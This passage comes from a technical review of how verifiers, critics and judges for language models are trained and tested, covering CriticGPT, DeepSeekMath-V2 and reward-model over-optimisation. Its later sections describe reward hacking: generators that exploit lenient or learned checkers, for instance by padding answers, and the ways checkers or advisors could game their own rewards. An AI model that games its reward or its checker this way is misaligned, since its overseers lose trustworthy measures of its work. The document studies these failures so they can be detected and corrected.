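### Longer lists and harder problems

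*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) had already tested critique-writing checkers on harder versions of their training tasks. The tasks were sorting a list of words alphabetically and joining the last letters of the words in a list. A program wrote perfect critiques for training. The checkers trained on lists of two to four words and then judged attempts at lists of five or six. Selecting answers with the critique-writing checker raised the average share of right answers from 5% to 45.3%, almost as high as selecting with an oracle. The procedure for checking is the same for long and short lists, so this is about the easiest shift a checker could face.

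Mathematics was a harder test. A language model wrote the training critiques using a reference solution, which the trained checker did not have. In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. One solution left out the second service and gave the total as $8 instead of $16. A checker that only gave scores rated this solution 0.999. The checker that wrote critiques calculated the price itself, found the error, and rated the solution 0.0015.

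After training only on grade-school problems like this, the critique-writing checker raised accuracy on the competition problems in MATH from 28% to 44.6%. On college mathematics, a single attempt was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for answers picked by the score-only checker and 56.1% for answers picked by the critique-writing checker. Critiques therefore helped on harder problems, but on college mathematics the score-only checker achieved more than half of the gain over a single attempt. These models are old, so the comparison between the two methods is more informative than the scores.

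### Advisors that learn from outcomes

A critique can also be useful while an agent is still working. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to advise an agent partway through a task. They paused the agent in the middle of a question that required several pieces of evidence and had the advisor write 16 pieces of advice. The agent then continued from that point once with each piece of advice, which earned a reward of 1 if the agent answered correctly and 0 otherwise. The answer key was the only oracle, and the agent did not change.

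When the agent was also Qwen3-4B and had the relevant passages to search, its success rate on new questions of this kind rose from 21.6% to 46.9%. Polezhaev and colleagues then moved a second advisor, trained on the same questions but with Wikipedia as the source, to web research and to customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent decided when to ask for help. The table shows success rates in per cent:

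| Agent and task | No advisor | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, web search | 27.0 | 28.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, shop | 44.7 | 42.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, airline | 31.3 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, web search | 48.8 | 46.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shop | 50.3 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, airline | 74.4 | 74.4 | 78.1 |

The trained advisor helped in all six cases, including with a much larger agent than the one it trained with. But there were only 64 web-search tasks, 40 shop tasks and 20 airline tasks, and the reported margins of error cover variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, not the uncertainty from having so few tasks. The version trained with supplied passages lowered the larger agent's web-search success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%.

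These results are not direct evidence about judging correctness, because the advisor never gives a verdict. On the web-search tasks, the smaller agent tended to stop too early and benefited most from advice to search further, while the larger one tended to keep searching and benefited most from advice to answer with what it had. An advisor can notice both problems without knowing whether an answer is right. Polezhaev and colleagues also warn that the method does not suit self-contained problems, such as ordinary maths questions, because the advisor could earn its reward by solving the problem and having the agent copy the answer.

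### When an answer key is not enough

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof, so they have no final answer to compare with a key. When a problem does have a final answer, grading only that answer also rewards lucky guesses. *PRIME* (2026) trained some generators on the final answer alone and others on both the answer and a language model's judgement of the reasoning. Adding this judgement raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%.

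In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek report that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious logical flaws. They therefore used mathematicians as the oracle. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked the mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

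The checker reads a proof without a reference solution, lists its problems, and gives it a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0.5 because of a gap in its third paragraph, a checker that invents a gap in the first paragraph and gives the proof 0.5 still earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a second model that judges critiques. Experts scored a set of critiques by whether the problems they named were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. The checker's reward then became

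R = R_score × R_meta,

so an entirely invented problem earns nothing, even if the score is right.

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The real gain may be smaller, because the critiques were rated by the same meta-verifier that the checker was trained to score well on. Wu and Raghunathan's self-trained verification addresses the same weakness by giving a teacher the solution, while the improvement here depends on experts reading critiques.

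Shao and colleagues later replaced expert labelling of new proofs with an automated procedure. The checker wrote many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier assessed every critique that reported a problem. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported problem held up, it got 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgement. The procedure relies on reported errors being easier to confirm than to find, and a proof still gets a score of 1 if every critique misses its flaw.

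Shao and colleagues used the checker's scores as a reward to train a generator that could also check its own work. The generator wrote many proofs of each competition problem, then critiqued and revised them until one passed all 64 of its checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Human experts graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and it had usually identified the real flaws in the others. This is a strong result for checking without a reference solution, but the checker had learned from expert scores on proofs of the same kind, so it is a withheld-oracle test.

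### Which shifts the checkers survived

The checkers generalized best across changes in notation and difficulty. Training FoVer's checkers on formal symbols raised their AUC on English by about ten points for both models, and in two studies, training on grade-school problems helped with competition problems. The evidence on difficulty comes almost entirely from mathematics, where harder problems mostly require more steps of a familiar kind.

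Transferring to new subjects was much harder. Maths checkers were still somewhat useful in physics and chemistry, but almost useless in law, philosophy and biology. Training on many subjects fixed this, mainly because the training data then included the new subjects. *ContextPRM*'s single-subject result is the best sign that a checker can learn something more general, but it comes from multiple-choice questions.

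The standard of rigour transferred worst. A checker trained on formal proofs penalised harmless rounding, while models trained on final answers accepted broken proofs. The rounding case is a single example, so the evidence is suggestive at most, but it is what one would expect if a checker learns its oracle's strictness as well as what counts as an error. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned the right standard for proofs only after training on mathematicians' judgements of individual proofs.

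## Moving checkers to open-ended work

Chat replies, short stories and design memos vary in quality, but there is no answer key for grading them. Researchers who test a checker on such work therefore compare its judgments with those of human raters or another language model. Either may make the same mistakes as the checker, so it matters a great deal which one was used.

### Planting errors on purpose

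A researcher can create a known answer by deliberately introducing a flaw into a piece of work. Even if nobody knows whether the original was good, whoever introduced the flaw knows at least one thing wrong with the new version. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI used this idea to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that writes critiques of code. Code was a convenient place to start, but the researchers wanted a method that would also work on long, open-ended tasks without a ground-truth reward.

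Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT answers that were mostly Python code, then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule was only loosely enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Each contractor then compared four critiques of the buggy code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained trivial or invented ones, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

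Here the rater has the privileged information. The critic sees only the question and the code, while the rater also has a description of the planted bug and can tell at once whether a critique found it. Raters agreed with one another more often when they had this description. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, though that comparison used GPT-4 instead of human raters.

In one published example, the task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir", which would also allow files in a folder called /safedir-old. CriticGPT flagged this problem and suggested a safer comparison. It also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else.

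On planted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human critics were contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On natural errors, which ChatGPT had made unaided and an earlier rater had noticed, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ordinary ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. This suggests that ChatGPT was about as good as the contractors at critiquing these errors.

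The 62.8% is a preference rate, not a measure of accuracy. The raters came from the same pool of contractors and did not know who had written each critique, but they could see a description of one known error. The description let them check whether a critique found that error, but not whether its other complaints were real, so a rater may have mistaken a confidently stated but invented problem for a real one.

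Inventions were common. Both models made up bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Longer critiques catch more real bugs and also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search that generates 28 candidate critiques and returns the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + b × number of passages criticised.

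Raising b makes critiques more thorough but also adds invented problems. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments achieved a better balance than the search did, producing critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's with fewer invented problems.

Training on planted bugs also narrowed what the critic looked for. Without the search, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural errors than on planted ones, and its critiques of natural errors could be less thorough than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. But ChatGPT had also been trained much more. CriticGPT caught more natural errors and made fewer false complaints than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so some of what it learned from planted bugs carried over to natural errors.

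Only one of McAleese and colleagues' experiments used an oracle to score the final outcome. For hard programming-contest problems, they paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to the contractors' choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that too little effort went into the critiques by comparison, since finding a correct solution took many samples and the critic got only one sample per critique. A current critic might well do better. Still, the contractors' liking for critiques of ordinary code did not guarantee that such critiques would help them choose correctly on harder code.

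Another of their experiments is more encouraging for work like the memo. They trained classifiers to say whether a piece of code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model that gives the wrong verdict may therefore still be able to point to the flaw. A specific objection is more useful to a memo's author than a bare yes or no, because the author can investigate it.

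### An audit of answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks were not code, so they were unlike the critic's training. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

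These two percentages have different denominators. The 24% covers only the answers the critic flagged, and the share it flagged is not reported. If it flagged 2,000 of 10,000 answers, reviewers would confirm 480 serious problems, compared with about 120 if they reread 2,000 random answers without help, so the critic would make their time four times as productive. But we still wouldn't know how many problems it missed in the other 8,000 answers.

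The rate may have been higher because the critic directed reviewers to real problems they would otherwise have missed, or because its critiques persuaded them to accept problems that were not there. Nobody had planted errors in these answers, so there were no reference descriptions to check the critiques against. Showing reviewers some deliberately false critiques as well would have measured how easily they were persuaded. Both effects probably contributed, and the audit is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that a critic trained on code can help with other work. Reviewers also declined to confirm a serious problem in 76% of the flagged answers, so the critic's objections were useful for finding possible problems but still needed to be checked.

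Some kinds of planted errors train checkers better than others. Chi and Wang's template errors, for example, helped checkers only a little with ordinary maths solutions. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the errors, which might produce mistakes closer to the ones models make naturally.

The method could be extended to design memos. A security engineer could edit one paragraph of a memo about handling passwords to recommend an outdated way of storing them. The edited memo is then worse than the original, which gives the pair a reliable label even if nobody knows how good either memo is on its own. This works best for flaws that a local edit can introduce. It is much harder to produce a memo in which every paragraph is sound but the proposal solves the wrong problem.

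### Anchoring a critic in checkable tasks

Planting errors takes a lot of human work. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead tried to improve judgments of open-ended work using the checkable tasks already in its training. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), describes a language model that acts as both generator and critic.

The developers first fine-tuned the model on preference data so that it could compare responses. During reinforcement learning, the generator writes several responses to an open-ended prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics are general, such as answering the actual question clearly, while others forbid particular tricks, such as opening with praise for the question. Human annotators write further rubrics for specific kinds of request.

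The generator also trains on mathematics, logic and code, where programs can check many of the results. The developers use its attempts at these checkable tasks to keep updating the critic. They argue that this grounds the critic's subjective judgments in verifiable data, so progress on checkable tasks also improves its judgment of tasks without an answer key.

Errors in the critic's ranking affect the generator through the training objective. For a prompt x with K responses yᵢ, training minimises the average of

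[r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ log(π(yᵢ | x)/π_old(yᵢ | x))]².

Here r is the reward, r̄ is the average reward of the K responses, π_old is the model before the update, π is the model being trained, and τ controls how far π can move from π_old. The bracket is zero when the logarithm equals (r − r̄)/τ. With τ = 1, training pushes a response whose reward is 0.4 above average towards being e^0.4 (about 1.5) times as likely as it was under π_old. Only the difference from the average counts, so a critic that overrates every response by the same amount doesn't affect training, but one that scores a dull story above a good one trains the generator to write dull stories.

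The finished model did well on open-ended tasks. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, which is judged by a language model, it had a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for the best of the six other models tested. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous responses, with over 3,000 votes. These votes measure what users like, not correctness, but they come from people rather than from the critic or another model.

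These scores are for the generator after all its training, so they can't show what the critic updates contributed. *Kimi K2* includes no version trained with a fixed critic and does not report how accurate the critic was before and after the updates. The preference data or the rubrics could explain the whole result. A fair test would freeze the critic in one run, update it in another, keep everything else the same, and compare both critics' judgments of creative writing with human judgments.

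The developers acknowledge that the model may sound more certain than it should because the rubrics forbid disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer. Updating the critic on checkable tasks is unlikely to correct this, because a key that marks only the final answer gives a right answer the same credit whether or not the model expressed doubt.

### Pairs with a known winner

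A developer can also train a judge directly on pairs of answers whose correctness can be checked. The judge reads a right and a wrong solution to the same maths problem, reasons in writing, and earns a reward if it picks the right one. Such pairs are easy to produce, and judging two memos has the same format. But the judge can also learn things from these pairs other than how to check a solution.

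Suppose the judge can settle 80% of maths pairs by checking the working, and the right solution is the more conventional one in 70% of the remaining pairs. The judge then learns from the reward to prefer the conventional solution when it can't settle a pair this way. Its accuracy on maths is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 94%.

On memos, the judge might settle only 10% of pairs by checking, for instance because one memo contradicts itself. If it picks the more conventional memo in the remaining pairs, and that memo is better in half of them, the judge's accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. If the conventional memo is better in only 40% of them, the judge's accuracy drops to 46%, which is worse than guessing.

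Memos give the judge much less to check than maths does, so a cue that decided a fifth of its verdicts on maths now decides nine tenths on memos. This happens even though every training label in this example is correct and the judge's ability to check has not got worse. Accuracy on checkable pairs would not reveal the shift. A developer could get some warning by looking separately at the pairs where the judge's written reasoning does not identify a specific mistake.

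A little evidence suggests that practice at solving problems improves a model's judging even when it never trains as a judge. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems without an answer key. The main reward was for attempts that matched the model's own majority answer. A small additional reward favoured attempts in which the model's uncertainty varied overall but changed smoothly from one part to the next. Afterwards, the model judged 1.24 points more accurately on CriticBench, a test of critique. A gain this small could easily depend on the choice of benchmark.

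Gwak and Ritter also had a separate judge rate the reasoning in solutions that all had correct final answers. The judge tended to prefer solutions chosen for the model's confidence to random ones. For the smaller of two models, wins exceeded losses by 13 percentage points. For solutions chosen by the uncertainty pattern, losses exceeded wins by 8 points. Yet in several settings, training that favoured the uncertainty pattern produced the better model, so a judge's ratings of reasoning don't reliably identify which solutions are useful for training.

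### Varying the prompts and the reward

Experiments on generators offer indirect evidence about which rewards improve open-ended work. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in several runs, each with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts, and varied only the source of the prompts and the reward. In some runs, the reward depended on whether the final answer matched a reference answer. In others, it came from a preference reward model, which was trained on people's choices between responses and was given no reference answer.

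| Prompts | Reward | Maths score | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths | reference answer | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Maths | preference reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | reference answer | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many subjects | preference reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Half maths, half chat | preference reward model | 78.6% | 54.0% |
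| Chat | preference reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

The maths score is accuracy on 500 competition problems. The chat win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's response to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

Training on maths with an answer key raised the chat win rate by 25.6 points, so rewarding right answers improves something that affects the judge's verdicts on conversation. But more training of this kind may not add much. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained against reference answers on 46 times as many prompts, drawn from many subjects, had a win rate of only 30.3%.

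The preference reward model helped most on prompts whose responses can differ in many ways that people care about besides correctness. Using it instead of the reference answer added 4.4 points on competition maths prompts, where solutions differ mainly in whether they are right, and 12.7 on questions from many subjects. Keeping the preference reward model but switching from maths prompts to open-ended chat prompts added another 26.9 points.

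Later training on checkable tasks can also undo some of the improvement. When Yin and colleagues continued training the chat-trained model on maths with an answer key, its maths score rose from 79.2% to 80.4%, but its chat win rate fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. Training with an answer key doesn't reward the qualities that made the model's chat responses good.

A language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, gave the final scores for chat. When Yin and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the win rate after maths training with the answer key fell from 29.9% to 8.9%, and the rate after chat training with the preference reward model fell from 61.2% to 21.9%. The order stayed the same, which supports the main finding, but scores that drop by about two thirds when the judge changes are not ground truth. No people rated the responses. The judges and the preference reward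 model may also share biases learned from similar data, which would favour the models trained on that reward.

The experiment does not test whether a checker trained on checkable work can judge open-ended work. It scored questions that had reference answers against those answers, and scored chat with a reward model trained on human preferences. To test transfer, researchers would have to train a checker only on checkable tasks, use it to reward chat responses, and compare the resulting win rate with the 29.9% and 61.2% above. This would take fairly little compute, since each of Yin and colleagues' runs took about three hours on eight GPUs.

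Their results do include a transfer in the opposite direction. Using the preference reward model as the reward improved the maths score almost as much as using the answer key did, even though the reward model had no access to the answers. The maths scores were based on an answer key, so this result is more reliable than the chat win rates. But it is only weak evidence that the reward model can grade maths, because training on chat prompts alone gave the same improvement. Much of the gain probably came from abilities the model already had, which almost any sensible reward could bring out.

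### Graders with a source document

Giving the grader extra material can make an open-ended answer easier to check. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, started from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A large language model turned passages from them into questions and wrote a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria for each question. The generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question. A separate judge model saw the generator's answer, the rubric and the source passage, and gave each criterion a score sⱼ between 0 and its weight wⱼ. The reward was the share of the available marks,

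r = Σ sⱼ/W, where W = Σ wⱼ.

Suppose the question is why a type of battery loses capacity. The rubric gives 4 marks for the right mechanism, 2 for the temperatures at which it occurs, 2 for how researchers measured it, and 1 for each of two caveats. An answer that explains the mechanism and half of the measurement earns (4 + 1)/10, or 0.5. The same answer might earn nothing under a right-or-wrong verdict, and the generator would then get no signal that the answer was partly right.

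Using several criteria can also make the reward less noisy. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance σ² on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the reward is σ²/M, where M = W²/Σwⱼ². In the battery example, M is 100/26 ≈ 3.8, so the five unequally weighted criteria reduce noise as much as 3.8 equally weighted ones would. Errors shared across criteria do not average out. If the judge adds 0.1 to every criterion's score whenever an answer sounds confident, the reward for that answer is 0.1 too high no matter how many criteria the rubric has.

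Bhattarai and colleagues describe this as learning with privileged information. The generator never imitates the grader, so there is no imitation gap. But the quality of the grader's material depends on its source, and here a language model decided which points in each passage deserved marks. An expert who gave a correct answer that the passage did not mention could score badly.

On new questions of the same type, the generator's share of the marks rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Fine-tuning on questions and answers from the same documents gave 41.8%. The same judge gave both these marks and the training rewards, so part of the gain may come from the generator learning to produce answers that this judge scores highly. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this and have not yet compared the judge's marks with those of people or other judges.

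No criterion in the rubric has a negative weight, so a false statement lowers the score only if the judge deducts marks from a criterion that the answer would otherwise satisfy. A generator without access to the passage could therefore gain by listing every plausible mechanism and caveat, since some might match. A scientist would find such an answer less useful than a shorter one that took a definite position.

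Bhattarai and colleagues also tested the generator on four benchmarks with real answer keys:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Main) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| Hardest part of the same science set (GPQA Diamond) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

Rewards based on a model's judgment therefore improved results that the judge did not score. The science gains may overstate the improvement, because the model started at the level of guessing on these four-option questions. It may have lacked the knowledge, or it may often have failed to give its answer in a form that the scoring program accepted. Correcting the second problem would raise the score without improving the model's understanding of science. The gain on the hardest part was 16 more right answers out of 198,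 from a single training run.

These results also concern a generator. The judge model did not change during training and always had the passage and the rubric. How well it would grade without them is unknown.

For a design memo, the nearest equivalent of a source passage might be hindsight. A grader could read an old memo along with the project's later history, including proxy outcomes such as how much of the resulting code survived, while the checker saw only the memo. The grades would then partly reflect luck, because a good proposal can fail when a company changes its plans. Luck would matter less if the rubric scored whether specific predictions in the memo came true rather than whether the project succeeded.

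### General skill or partial skill

Judging may be a general skill that checkable tasks are a good way to practise. Finding a mistake in a proof or a memo requires a reader to compare each claim with the evidence rather than trust fluent writing. Checkable tasks reward this habit with exact feedback. Two results are consistent with this. In the audit of "flawless" answers, a critic trained on code led reviewers to problems in work that was mostly not code. Tang and colleagues' mathematics-trained critic also improved on science questions, although part of that improvement came from questions about mathematics.

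The other reading is that training on checkable tasks improves only the part of quality that those tasks measure. CriticGPT stopped reporting kinds of error that were rare among the bugs planted in its training data. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, models trained against reference answers remained far behind on chat, even with many more prompts. The maths checkers that Zeng and colleagues applied to law and philosophy barely improved on a majority vote.

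Much of a memo consists of claims that have definite answers, such as whether a library supports a certain feature or whether three cost estimates add up to a given total. On both readings, a checker trained on code could become better at catching mistakes in these claims. The readings differ on whether the same training improves its judgment of the proposal as a whole, such as whether the proposal addresses the right problem or is worth its cost.

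Planted flaws could help decide between them. Experienced engineers could damage some memos by adding a factual or arithmetical mistake, and others by substituting a worse overall choice and arguing for it just as well. Researchers would then ask a checker to pick the undamaged version of each memo, before and after training it only on unit-test results. With 400 pairs of each kind, a rise from 60% to 68% would be about 2.4 standard errors, enough to notice. Several engineers would have to agree that each substituted choice was worse, so the labels for those pairs would be expert opinion rather than ground truth. If training improved the checker only on the first kind of damage, developers could still use its specific objections, but they would have little reason to trust its verdict on the whole memo.

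## What happens when a generator is optimised against the checker

A checker's accuracy on a fixed test set measures how often it is right about typical work. But best-of-K selection and training on the checker's scores both favour whatever scores highest, and some of that work scores highly only because the checker is wrong about it. This is why the solutions Cobbe and colleagues selected got worse when they sampled too many.

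### A few bad mistakes in best-of-K

Suppose a checker gives every attempt one of three scores, and 1,000 attempts at a problem divide as follows:

| Score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 500 |
| High | 300 | 90 |
| Very high | 0 | 10 |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often the top-scoring attempt is right:

P_K = Σ (R_b^K − R_{b−1}^K) c_b.

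The sum runs over the scores b from lowest to highest. R_b is the share of attempts that score b or lower, and c_b is the share of right answers among attempts that score exactly b. The bracket is the chance that b is the highest score among K attempts. With eight attempts, the highest score is low with probability 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, and very high with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. In the remaining 90.6% of cases it is high, and the pick is then right 77% of the time. Accuracy changes with K like this:

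| Attempts (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks that are right | 40% | 54% | 66% | 70% | 65% | 40% | 6% |

The ten bad mistakes are 1% of attempts, but when the checker chooses among 64 attempts, it picks one of these mistakes 47% of the time. An ordinary test would hardly reveal them, because the checker's AUC is 0.79 and would be only 0.80 if those ten answers had scored low. But accuracy would then keep rising towards 77% as the number of attempts grew.

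Errors spread evenly over all attempts do less damage, though still a lot. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes an experiment with 32 attempts at each of 512 grade-school maths problems. A single attempt was right 20.9% of the time, and selecting among the attempts with perfect verdicts raised this to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random lowered it to 53.1%, a loss of more than two fifths of the gain.

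When a checker only accepts or rejects, the system can submit a random accepted attempt. Let s be the share of attempts that the checker accepts and a the share that it accepts and that are right. Iyengar shows that the success rate is then

S_K = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^K),

which never falls as K grows. If the checker in the example accepts everything that scores high or very high, a is 0.3 and s is 0.4, so success climbs to 75% and stays there. The collapse came from trusting differences among the highest scores. With another checker those differences might be informative, and finding out requires labelled attempts.

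### Over-optimisation in training

Training against a checker applies this pressure repeatedly, because each update starts from a generator that earlier updates have already moved towards high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised a generator against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

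The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. They measured how far the generator had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the original generator. The gain in gold score was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at 25 attempts, where d is 1.5, the entire gain would be gone at about 22,000 attempts, where d is 3. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 attempts, and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

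Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. Penalising the generator for moving away from its original version had only the same effect as stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that version.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

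Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true score. If the two variances are equal, this is half a point. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but the true score still rises. For it to fall, the errors must be worse among high scores, as in the best-of-K example.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measures how the peak gain in gold score changes with the amount of data used to train the proxy. Across proxies trained on M = 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed a + b√(log M). More labels therefore raise the peak slowly, with each eightfold increase in data adding a little less than the one before.

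### Recent measurements

The gold model was itself learned, so its scores were the truth only by definition. Newer experiments use more capable checkers or better oracles. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained generators on medical and science questions against two language-model graders. The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, and the stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. Under the weaker grader, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger grader reduced the problem, but throughout training the panel still rejected a substantial share of the criteria that this grader newly credited.

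A comparison in *RLAC* (2025) comes closest to the checkers in this report. It used a reward model trained on about 300,000 preference pairs drawn from a collection of coding problems with tests. Training a 7-billion-parameter generator against this model lowered its average score on coding benchmarks from 50.8 to 49.1, whereas training against the tests directly raised it to 52.3. A second generator started at 55.1 and reached 55.3 with the learned checker and 55.9 with the tests. The differences are small, but both generators scored lower with the learned checker than with the tests that supplied its labels.

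*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a cleaner test, though with deliberately weakened verifiers rather than learned ones. The generator trained against a lenient version of an exact verifier, while the exact verifier scored every output. After 150 steps the lenient score was 0.940, but the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667 because the generator had learned to pad its answers. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.871.

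### What the oracle exposed

In all these experiments, researchers had a second score that they trusted more than the checker's. A developer without the oracle lacks that second score, so they can't tell from a rising checker score whether the generator is improving or exploiting a weakness in the checker.

A checker's scores can diverge from true accuracy even when the generator only revises its solutions and is not trained. Wu and Raghunathan plotted both over successive rounds of critique and revision, and found that an untrained checker's scores rose while accuracy stayed flat. Solutions accepted by their trained checker were more likely to be right in later rounds, while those accepted by the untrained checker were not. Measuring accuracy required an answer key, so the same plot couldn't be made for revisions of something like a design memo, which has none.

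A developer can also use the oracle to decide when to stop optimising. In the best-of-K example, the best choice is seven attempts, but a developer with only the scores would have no reason to prefer seven to 256. Iyengar's planning method chooses such settings well, but it needs a pilot with labelled attempts, typically 8 to 64 per task. Correction during training similarly requires someone or something able to carry out audits. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward rose as its correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

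### How long a judge stays useful

Generators also change independently of the checker, as developers release better ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this on two datasets with answer keys, DeepScaleR (40,000 olympiad-style maths problems) and MMLU-Pro. Each judge read one right and one wrong response from the same generator and had to pick the right one. A pick counted only if the judge chose the right response with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

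GPT-4o wrote the training judgments, and the answer key sorted them into correct and incorrect. One recipe fine-tuned the judge on the correct judgments. Another used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes correct judgments more likely relative to incorrect ones, and a third combined the two. The weaker generators solved 17% to 26% of the DeepScaleR problems and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. The table shows the DPO judges' accuracy on new maths problems, in per cent:

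| Judge | Responses judged | Untrained | Trained on weaker generators | Then also on stronger | Trained on stronger only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | stronger | 27.8 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | stronger | 29.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 24B | stronger | 38.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| Llama 8B | weaker | 30.8 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Ministral 8B | weaker | 33.8 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
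| Mistral 24B | weaker | 40.8 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |

Singh and colleagues stress that every judge trained on weaker generators did worse on responses from stronger ones. The drop averaged 3.6 points across the three models and three recipes. But before any training as judges, the same models already scored 3.5 points lower on the stronger generators' responses, so those responses may simply be harder to judge.

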